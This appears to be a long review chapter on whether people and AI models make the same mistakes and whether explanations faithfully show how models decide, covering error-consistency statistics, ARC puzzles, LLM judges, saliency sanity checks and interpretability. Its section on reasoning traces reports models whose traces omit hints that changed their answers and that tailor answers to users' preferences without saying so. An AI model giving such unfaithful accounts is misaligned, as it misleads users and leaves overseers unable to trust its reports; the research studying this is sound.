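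Training data seems to affect which images a network gets wrong more than the network's design does. On line drawings, κ was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were trained on the same photographs. It was only 0.10 between ResNet-50 and a second ResNet-50 trained on versions of the photographs repainted in the style of various artworks. On silhouettes, the two values were close, at 0.71 and 0.67. The 2021 paper suggests that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, meaning patterns that predict the label in those pictures but not elsewhere. A hospital that wants a second model that makes different mistakes should ask what data each model was trained on, since a different design may not be enough.

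### What a value of κ means

It is hard to say whether a κ of 0.33 is large. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, supply an interpretation. Suppose two readers are equally accurate. On a share $c$ of cases the second copies the first and so is right or wrong along with her, and on the rest he answers independently. If $g$ is the agreement expected by chance, they agree on $c + (1-c)g$ of the cases, so

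$$\kappa = \frac{c + (1-c)g - g}{1-g} = c$$

When two observers are equally accurate, κ can be read as the share of responses that one copied from the other. Two people looking at cue-conflict images behave as if one had copied a third of the other's responses.

This makes it possible to estimate how much a second reader helps. If two readers each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, they share $10 + 90\kappa$ mistakes, which a second reading can't expose.

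| Pair of readers | κ on cue-conflict images | Mistakes they share, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.71 | 74 |
| Two people | 0.33 | 40 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.07 | 16 |
| Independent readers | 0 | 10 |

The table is only an illustration, because it applies values from strange pictures to readers who are each 90% accurate. But it shows how much a hospital could lose by replacing a human second reader with another network of the same kind.

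When accuracies differ, κ has a ceiling below 1. In the 2020 silhouette experiment, people averaged 75% and networks 54%. Even if a network at that level had been right only on pictures that people also got right, the two would have agreed on 79% of pictures. With chance agreement at 52%, κ could not have exceeded

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.56$$

The ceiling on κ matters most for judging a model that outperforms people. Suppose a clinician misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and a model misdiagnoses 20, all of them among those 100. The model fully meets Lipton's condition for handing over control because it errs only where the clinician does. Yet κ is only 0.31, and it would be 0 if the model made no mistakes.

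A low κ is therefore weak evidence of strange mistakes when the model is much more accurate than the people. In the 2021 results, differences in accuracy may have lowered κ on the 12 distortions where models outperformed people. On the other five, the maximum possible κ rose as a model's accuracy approached people's, so part of the apparent progress may reflect the higher maximum. Klein and colleagues point out that people also differed less from one another in accuracy than models differed from people, which tends to raise κ among people. They recommend choosing pictures that people get right half the time, because κ then equals the share of copied responses whatever the model's accuracy.

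κ is also noisy. To measure the uncertainty, Klein and colleagues drew new samples at random from the recorded answers, with repetition, and recalculated κ each time. With 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in 2021. Each condition in that study had between 160 and 640 pictures. Averaging over many conditions narrows the interval for a model's final score, but not enough to separate any model from its neighbors in the ranking.

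The main finding held in this check, with people still more consistent with each other than with models. The order of the models was only roughly reliable. About 94% of pairs of models kept their order from one sample to the next, and the rest were mostly too close to call. On Brain-Score, a public ranking that uses the same human data, CLIP was again the most consistent with people, but any of the top ten models could have been second. A company would need far more data to show that its classifier's mistakes are slightly more human than a rival's. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials for each person or model, on pictures that are neither very easy nor very hard.

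### Grading pictures by how hard people find them

The 2021 averages also mixed mild distortions with severe ones. Blur and noise have separate scales, so nobody can say which setting of one matches a given setting of the other. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalyzed the same human answers and graded each condition by its effect on people:

$$\text{difficulty score} = \frac{\bar l_{\text{altered}} - \bar l_{\text{unaltered}}}{s_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

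Here $\bar l$ is the average log-odds of people's accuracy, and $s$ is its standard deviation on unaltered pictures. A lower score means the pictures are harder. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 100%, so a fall from 99% to 98% counts for about as much as one from 67% to 50%.

The scores divided the distortions into four groups: some made almost no difference, some made the pictures moderately harder, some made them much harder, and some left people guessing. In the last group, people hardly agreed with each other about which pictures were difficult, so we can't learn anything about a model from its disagreement with them. Xu and colleagues therefore left these conditions out of their ranking of models.

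They also measured how often two parties give the same wrong label when both are wrong, which κ ignores. They averaged this with κ and divided the result by the corresponding figure for pairs of people. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, resembled people most consistently. On moderately harder pictures, convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did. On much harder pictures the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' κ with people fell almost to zero under blur and noise. People's κ with each other stayed above their κ with almost all the models.

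The vision transformers' poor result on moderately harder pictures calls for some caution, because they were often more accurate there than other models, and the ceiling on κ penalizes a model that is more accurate than people. Xu and colleagues had only four people's answers for each condition, and those answers came from the 2021 study, so they don't independently confirm the gap. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are much older than the assistants people now use, so the ranking may not apply to those assistants.

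People and models often failed on the same low-contrast pictures but seldom gave them the same wrong labels. If this happened with X-rays in a hospital, a clinician would know which ones to double-check but would have little idea what wrong diagnosis to expect from the model.

### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

Reasoning puzzles show the opposite pattern. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, coloring the answer cell by cell. Because the puzzles aren't multiple choice, a wrong answer can reveal what rule the solver had in mind.

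In one puzzle the rule is to color every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer colors the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples and fails on the third. The researchers reconstructed such rules automatically, using answers from more than 1,700 people:

1. They started from a short program that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a language for manipulating grids.
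2. They gave a language model the puzzle, the program and one wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer. They collected 15 attempts for each wrong answer, with limits of two, four or eight changed lines.
3. They ran each altered program and kept it only if it reproduced the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in all but the smallest grids. They also removed any lines that no longer affected the result.

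The third step protects the method from bad suggestions by the language model, but it can't prove that a person followed the reconstructed rule, because two or more programs often produce the same wrong answer. The method found a program for 49% of people's wrong attempts and 52% to 63% of the models'. The remaining attempts may have come from rules more complicated than the correct one, which this kind of editing is poorly suited to finding, or from no coherent rule at all.

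The reconstructed human rules were too simple. They averaged 19% shorter than the correct handwritten programs, on the puzzles that had them. The method explains some of this difference, since programs were also 5% shorter when the language model had to reproduce correct answers. For about a fifth of the human errors with a reconstruction, the reconstructed rule fitted some of the examples but not all. For a further 1.7%, the rule fitted every example but gave a different answer from the official one, so it was arguably as valid as the intended rule. The most common fault was making the result depend on the wrong feature, such as an object's position instead of its shape.

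Models made the same kinds of mistakes as people. LeGris and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open models that write out their reasoning, and ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of effort. People average about 60% on these puzzles on a single attempt. The table's third column shows how much shorter the error programs were than programs reconstructed from correct answers. The last column shows the range of AUROC values for three classifiers that used the program changes to tell a model's errors from people's. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

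| Model | Accuracy | Extra shortening | AUROC against human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% | 0.68–0.77, with medium effort |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% | 0.68–0.77, with low effort |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 19% | 0.57–0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% | 0.58–0.61 |

The classifiers could not reliably distinguish the errors of the two more accurate configurations from human errors. This suggests that the errors are similar but doesn't show that they are the same, because the comparison covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and every configuration made mistakes, and the classifiers used little more than counts of which operations had changed. Those counts also differed in some ways. About 12% of human errors skipped a single drawing or coloring step, compared with 2% to 9% of the models' errors, and the models more often inserted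 unneeded arithmetic.

People and models nevertheless tended to fail on different puzzles. When LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 puzzles by success rate, the rank correlation between people and a model ranged from 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relation. Between model configurations, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.82, but this overstates how much different models agree, because three of the four configurations are the same model at different levels of effort. Without a figure for how well two separate groups of people would agree, it is also unclear how much of the gap comes from having few attempts at each puzzle.

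If a model makes a familiar kind of mistake, a user can check for it even when she can't predict where it will occur. If she knows that the model tends to settle on a rule that fits only part of the evidence, she can test its answer against every example, as she would with a colleague's. But she can't limit her checks to the puzzles she finds hard, because the model may have failed on one she finds easy. The strongest models now solve nearly all the puzzles in this collection, so harder puzzles are needed to find out whether their mistakes follow the same pattern.

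### Questions that people find easy

Some researchers look for mistakes that models make but people rarely do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave three people and six leading models 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. The people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the models, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its strength in reasoning and programming.

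κ is useless in a case like this. With accuracies of 96.1% and 10.6%, it can't rise above about 0.01, wherever the errors fall. The plain count of problems that people solved and the models didn't is more informative. It says little about how often such failures occur in ordinary use, however, since these problems depend on careful scanning that many everyday tasks don't require.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual reasoning. In 53% of them, the model misperceived what was in the picture. In 41%, it misjudged something the picture only implied, such as a hidden quantity or a person's motive. Only 5% came from faulty logic. A model's sound argument about an X-ray is therefore poor evidence that the model has read the X-ray correctly.

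How researchers choose the questions also affects what such tests can show. If they keep only questions that models fail, the test will find failures however rare those are in practice. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which presents a set of 2,876 visual questions, argues that researchers should ignore models' results when establishing that people can solve a problem. It also filters out ambiguous questions, so that a wrong answer is more likely to reflect poor perception than a misunderstanding of the task.

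### When one model checks another

Checking every answer by hand is expensive, so developers increasingly have one language model grade another. The value of this depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap with a variant of κ for multiple-choice questions. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that two models give to option $o$, their observed agreement over $N$ questions is

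$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{questions}}\;\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

This is the probability that the two would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The researchers then correct it for chance agreement in the same way as κ. The result reflects which wrong option each model prefers, and it does not treat two models as opposites when one gives an option 49% and the other gives it 51%.

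In the first experiment, nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

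Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who favor candidates like themselves, but shared mistakes could produce the same pattern without any such preference. A judge with no answer key must rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would also have given. In the earlier table, a second reader with a κ of 0.71 shared 74 of the first reader's 100 mistakes. A judge that similar to the model it grades could miss most of the model's errors, and its score would then overstate the model's accuracy.

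The mistakes of different models may become more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes coincided, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The data came from open models and multiple-choice tests, and most of these models are now well behind the best. *An Exam for Active Observers* reports that the six newer models it tested solved largely different problems. This is weak evidence against the trend, because none of the six solved more than nine problems.

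Differences between models can also help in training. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, larger models learned from labels produced by smaller ones. The larger model gained more on tasks where the two had made less similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy. As with the judges, this is a correlation, because nobody has yet made one model less similar to another without also changing what it can do.

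### Correcting "non-human" errors

Developers might also try to remove the mistakes that people would not make. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) add two small programs to an image classifier that sorts cases into fine categories, such as seven kinds of skin lesion. The first program uses the classifier's probabilities to predict whether its answer is wrong. If it predicts an error, the second program predicts whether the error is "human-like", such as confusing two benign lesions, or "non-human", such as calling a malignant lesion benign. If the second program predicts a non-human error, the system changes a benign answer to the most probable malignant category, or a malignant answer to the most probable benign one.

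The labels are misleading, because the researchers did not compare the classifier's answers with people's. They define a non-human error by the boundary it crosses, and they acknowledge that people also make some of these errors with skin lesions. In effect, the method tests for mistakes that are likely to be serious, whether or not a clinician would make them.

It reduced those mistakes in all three of their tests. Confusions between cats and dogs fell by 8%, confusions between healthy and cancerous prostate tissue by 13%, and confusions between benign and malignant skin lesions by 34%. The skin-lesion result looks less impressive once the two directions of error are separate:

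| Error on skin lesions | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |

All the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The method avoided 78 of them but missed three more cancers. Those three could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the method prevents missed cancers, the more dangerous error. The exchange is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than 26 times as harmful as a false alarm. The result was better on prostate tissue, where missed cancers fell from 136 to 115.

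A simpler approach achieved much of the gain on skin lesions. The same type of network, trained only to separate benign from malignant lesions, did so correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the original classifier and 90.4% after correction. A developer who knows which confusion matters most can train a network directly to avoid it. To remove errors that are non-human in the ordinary sense, she would first need to know how clinicians label the same lesions.

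## Tests of whether explanations show how a model decides

An explanation could justify trust in a model in two ways. It could reveal that a model scores well for a bad reason, so that a developer can repair the model or a hospital can refuse it. It could also show a user what a single prediction was based on, so that she can check it. Both uses require the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computed. An unfaithful explanation can hide the bad reason, and it leads the user to check the wrong thing.

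### The asthma rule and models a person can read

The standard example of a model that scores well for a bad reason is one that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers discovered this. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. On one set of records, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs.

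A less accurate method, which produced if-then rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to remove it, for example by retraining without the asthma variable, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and so look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but stored it in one weight that they could change.

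Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient, plus contributions from a few pairs of facts:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of death, and each $f_j$ is a curve that the developer can plot. With a baseline risk of about 10%, $\beta_0$ is about −2.2. Being over 85 adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. A patient with both who is otherwise average has a predicted risk of 30%.

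On 14,199 patients with 46 recorded facts each, the model had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for the best of the less readable methods. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, adds that the new model was as accurate as the best of the 1990s neural networks. The model's graphs showed the asthma pattern again, as well as lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

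Such a model needs no separate test of faithfulness, because the graphs are the computation. But a reader still has to recognize which graphs are wrong. The asthma graph contradicts basic medical knowledge. A small jump in risk at age 86 is harder to judge, since doctors may treat patients over 85 differently or the jump may be an accident of the data. Correcting a graph also takes outside knowledge. Setting the asthma curve to zero makes the model ignore asthma, but asthmatic patients who don't receive hospital care are at higher risk than average. If nearly all asthmatic patients in the records received that care, the records can't show how much higher the risk is without it, so an expert has to draw the curve by hand.

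Caruana and colleagues also used this kind of model to explain single predictions. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning to the hospital within 30 days, the largest contributions came from the number of past stays, including 19 in the previous year. A clinician can check those counts against the patient's file, but they are only part of the reason for the prediction. The six largest contributions add up to about 1.5, while the prediction is about 5 points above the baseline on the same scale. The rest came from some of the model's other 4,450 terms.

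### Local approximation

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds a small model of this sort to explain a single prediction by a large model that nobody can read.

1. The program makes many altered copies of the case, for example by changing some of a patient's recorded facts or graying out patches of an image.
2. It runs the large model $f$ on every copy $z$.
3. It gives each copy a weight $\pi(z)$, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
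4. It fits a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum of a few variables, to the large model's outputs by minimizing $\sum_z \pi(z)\,[f(z)-g(z)]^2$. The weights in $g$ are the explanation.

The usual test of faithfulness is how closely $g$ matches $f$ on nearby cases. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this test is too weak. A stand-in that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Even a stand-in that almost always agrees may use different variables. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race had a weight in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race.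 But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so it could have had a weight in the simple model even if COMPAS never used it. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

LIME avoids some of this by altering facts separately. For example, removing a patient's asthma and leaving her wheezing shows which of the two the model responds to. But the altered patients may be unlike any in the training data, so the model's response to them may not show how it decides about real patients. Fitting the stand-in to real records instead brings back the problem of variables that occur together.

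LIME would probably have revealed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia networks, but only if someone had used it to explain the prediction for an asthmatic patient. Removing asthma from that patient's record should have raised the predicted risk. Anyone who looked through the readable model's graphs could see the pattern without choosing a particular patient.

### Saliency maps

For images, the most common explanation is a saliency map. The simplest kind computes the gradient $\partial S/\partial x$, where $S$ is the score that a network gives to a label and $x$ is the image. The gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score. Several methods modify this to get cleaner pictures. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional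 layer and gives a coarse map of regions.

A saliency map, which highlights parts of an image, can expose a bad reason if that reason corresponds to a distinct part of the image. Rudin mentions a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from a certain type of machine. A map highlighting the word would be enough to reveal the problem. But highlighting a patch of lung doesn't show how the network used it. Rudin shows maps of one photograph in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

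In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised the best-known test of whether a saliency map depends on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. In a second test, they compared maps from a properly trained network with maps from one trained on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize.

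Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, alone and combined with Grad-CAM. In the first test, the maps from both versions hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. Looking at the maps was a poor way to detect such failures. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomized much of the network, although the correlation between the old and new values had dropped to zero.

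Researchers still use the weight test, and some commonly used methods still fail it. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a crop-disease classifier, using 40 images from the apple categories. The table gives the rank correlation between the maps before and after the weights were changed.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
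| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad's maps barely changed when the model lost the layers that identify the disease. They had also highlighted the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's maps had. That would normally count in their favor, but almost any image filter can pick out a spot on a leaf, so highlighting one doesn't show that the classifier used it.

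Whether a map passes can depend on how the researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests an image model on medical scans, one method's maps from before and after full randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would suggest failure, but their top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative values have high cosine similarity whatever they highlight. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops another popular measure, structural similarity, because it can stay high for reasons unrelated to the learned weights.

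*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that a failed test doesn't always mean the method is flawed, because features of the task can confound the comparison. On tasks designed to remove this problem, Guided Backpropagation did as well as plain gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the job at hand.

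Another test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the order the map ranks them. If the map is faithful, the network's score for the label should rise quickly. In *qZACH-ViT*, some methods did well on tests that alter the image in this way, yet their maps stayed nearly identical, by cosine similarity, after randomization. A clinician looking at a heat map over an X-ray therefore needs to know which method produced it and how that method performed on the network being used.

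### Reasoning traces

A language model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, can leave out something that changed the answer, even though it looks like a direct record of how the model decided. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a remark such as that an expert favors option B, and select the cases where the answer switches to B. They then check whether the trace mentions the remark. Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, with six kinds of hint. In the cases where the answer switched to the hinted option, 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's mentioned the hint.

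In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average was 53.9% for hints designed to invite flattery. These rates depend on how researchers classify the text, and Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The results are therefore weak evidence that traces have become more faithful since 2025. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows that counting only traces that end in a correct answer also changes the result.

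Users often see the answer without the reasoning trace. A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of Young's traces but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the admission. The answers might also omit it because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning, but either way the user doesn't learn of the hint.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested a situation closer to everyday use. They gave 15 open models questions with room for opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue to what the user would like to hear. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as the user's emails. It either summarized the user's views plainly or gave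 raw material from which the model had to infer them. A reasoning trace counted as faithful only if it recorded the decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the sign came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and also when they had to infer the preference. There was a related gap in how often answers followed the preference with no record of the decision. Asking the models to attribute everything to its source narrowed that gap for seven models and widened it for four.

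The size of these differences is uncertain because some of the matching answers may be coincidences. Each question appeared with signs of two opposite preferences, so a model that ignored the signs and always took the same side would match half the time. The actual match rates were 43% to 58%. Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the model had given no firm answer without the sign, but this doesn't prove that the sign determined which side it took. Where it didn't, there was no such influence for the trace to record, so signs with less influence would make traces look less faithful.

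A second experiment did not depend on whether the trace stated the decision. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, tried to detect tailored answers with and without the trace. Reading the trace helped very little compared with reading the answer alone. With the trace, the model's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.73, an improvement of at most 0.019, and there was no clear improvement when the sign came through a tool. A weaker detector gained slightly more, 0.020 to 0.027.

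A trace can also mention the true influence and still not be the means by which the model reached its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured what each step contributes. They cut a trace off before and after a step, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and compared how often it arrived at its original answer:

$$\text{contribution} = \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid \text{step included}) - \Pr(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before it})$$

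In one geometry problem, two sentences about a possible error in the model's own reasoning looked equally important. The first had no effect, but the second raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. For a small model without extended reasoning, only 1.8% of steps on mathematics problems made a clear difference of more than ten points. Language models that read the traces were poor at identifying these steps, especially when the final answer was correct.

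Du and colleagues then planted a hint in 100 questions about everyday moral conflicts. The hint reduced the share of traces with at least one step that mattered from 58% to 15%, and the model gave the hinted answer 95% of the time. In most of these cases the hint had settled the answer before the reasoning began, so no later step could change the odds much. A step with zero contribution may still be necessary, because the model might always write an equivalent step when it starts again from that point.

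Traces are more informative on hard questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, partway through their traces: training a probe to read the answer from the hidden states, interrupting the model to make it answer at once, and asking another model what answer the text so far indicated. On questions that mostly need recall, the first two methods could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the text indicated it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text indicated the answer about as early as its hidden states did. The difference between the two kinds of question was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B. Passages in which a model backtracked or reversed a conclusion appeared almost only in responses where the probe's output also shifted sharply.

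A user can therefore take some reassurance from a reasoning trace that works through a hard problem, and should take a suspicious reason in it seriously. If a language model wrote that a patient's asthma made her safe to send home, the clinician would have found the fault. If the trace didn't mention asthma, that would be much weaker evidence that the model had ignored it.

### Features that mark a name as familiar

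Researchers can also look inside a language model for the part of the computation that decides whether it answers. Many pieces of information overlap in a model's hidden state $h$. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Most of the amounts $a_i$ are zero in any given case, which makes it easier to see what each direction responds to. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found some directions that are active when a model processes a name it can recall facts about, and others that are active when it processes a name it can't. The same directions distinguished known from unknown names of athletes, films, songs and cities.

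They then intervened, adding a multiple of one direction to the hidden state while the model was running:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

This could make the model decline questions about names it knew, or invent facts when it would otherwise have declined. The "unknown" direction also weakened the components that look up facts about a name, which partly explains the effect. Anthropic described a similar mechanism in its Claude models in 2025. A circuit for declining is active by default, and features for known names switch it off. Anthropic suggested that Claude often invents facts when these features switch off the circuit by mistake.

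The intervention is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between hidden states and wrong answers, because the researchers changed the direction themselves and the behavior followed. It shows that the direction can control whether the model answers, but not that it causes most ordinary refusals. A large $\alpha$ may push the hidden state outside its normal range, and other mechanisms may also produce refusals. A stricter test is to remove the direction where it is naturally active and see whether the refusals stop. The label "familiar" is also the researchers' interpretation, and the direction might track something closely related, such as how often a name appears in print.

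These results count against Ackermann and Emanuilov's view that a language model has no basis for deciding when to abstain. The basis is narrow, though, because a model can recognize a footballer's name without having information about his birthday, and a signal of familiarity would then encourage a guess. Ferrando and colleagues also found features that seem to represent uncertainty and that predict wrong answers. These would be more useful to someone checking a particular answer, but the fact that they predict errors doesn't show that the model uses them.

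### Rudin and Shen on whether trust needs interpretability

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants developers to build readable models from the start instead of relying on unfaithful explanations. She argues that this seldom reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful variables, as in medical or criminal records. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, nearly three in four forms will contain an error. Rudin suggests forbidding black-box models in high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well.

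Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first and gradually stop. Shen cares about how a model behaves, and anyone who can run it at will can measure its performance on any task. Examining a model's internals is not enough, because even programmers who understand their code still test it.

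The asthma example supports Shen's claim that readability isn't necessary. Someone with access to the neural network could have run each patient's record with and without asthma and seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Repeating this for all 46 variables would have been easy, though covering every pair would have meant 1,035 combinations. The example also supports his claim that readability isn't sufficient. The if-then rules, the logistic regression and the additive model were all readable, but they all learned the bad pattern, and it took people with medical knowledge to recognize that it was wrong.

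Shen's claim that running the model is sufficient is weaker. Running a model yields predictions, but measuring its performance also requires the right answers. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed that asthmatic patients die less often. The hospital needed to know what happens to asthmatic patients who are sent home, but it could not ethically send them home to find out. Shen accepts that people must reason from indirect evidence when the relevant data are missing, and that interpretability is especially good at exposing points of failure. In this case, Rudin's advice was more useful, and following it did not reduce accuracy.

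Medical devices fit Shen's account better. A patient can feel whether her pulse is regular, so she can notice failures, and a pacemaker's past performance remains relevant when people rely on it. Rudin's proposed rule would ban such a device only if a readable alternative worked equally well. The two disagree more sharply when a black box is clearly more accurate than any readable model. Shen would trust the black box more, provided it has a proven record on the task. Rudin writes that she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that needs a black box, but her strongest evidence comes from tables of data, not images. The choice is harder for X-rays, and the pneumonia classifier from Guangzhou shows that a good record at one site may not hold at another.

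Whether a model's past accuracy is enough reason to trust it can depend on who uses it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, observes that the pneumonia model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment. Past accuracy remains a fair guide for an insurer that only forecasts deaths, because forecasting does not change the patients' care. A hospital that acted on the forecasts would change that care, so past accuracy could be a poor guide.

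## Experiments on how people judge a model's confidence and mistakes

A hospital can study a model's past performance before buying it, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has only the reply to judge by. Chatbots rarely show how likely an answer is to be right, even when the developer could estimate it. Psychologists and economists have tested in experiments what people infer from such replies and what they expect of a model after seeing it succeed or fail.

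### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from token probabilities but didn't show it to the 301 participants. Each participant read 40 questions and a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

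Each cell below gives the calibration error (ECE), then the AUROC.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10; 0.75 | 0.26; 0.59 | 0.15; 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15; 0.75 | 0.29; 0.60 | 0.23; 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14; 0.78 | 0.17; 0.59 | 0.11; 0.69 |

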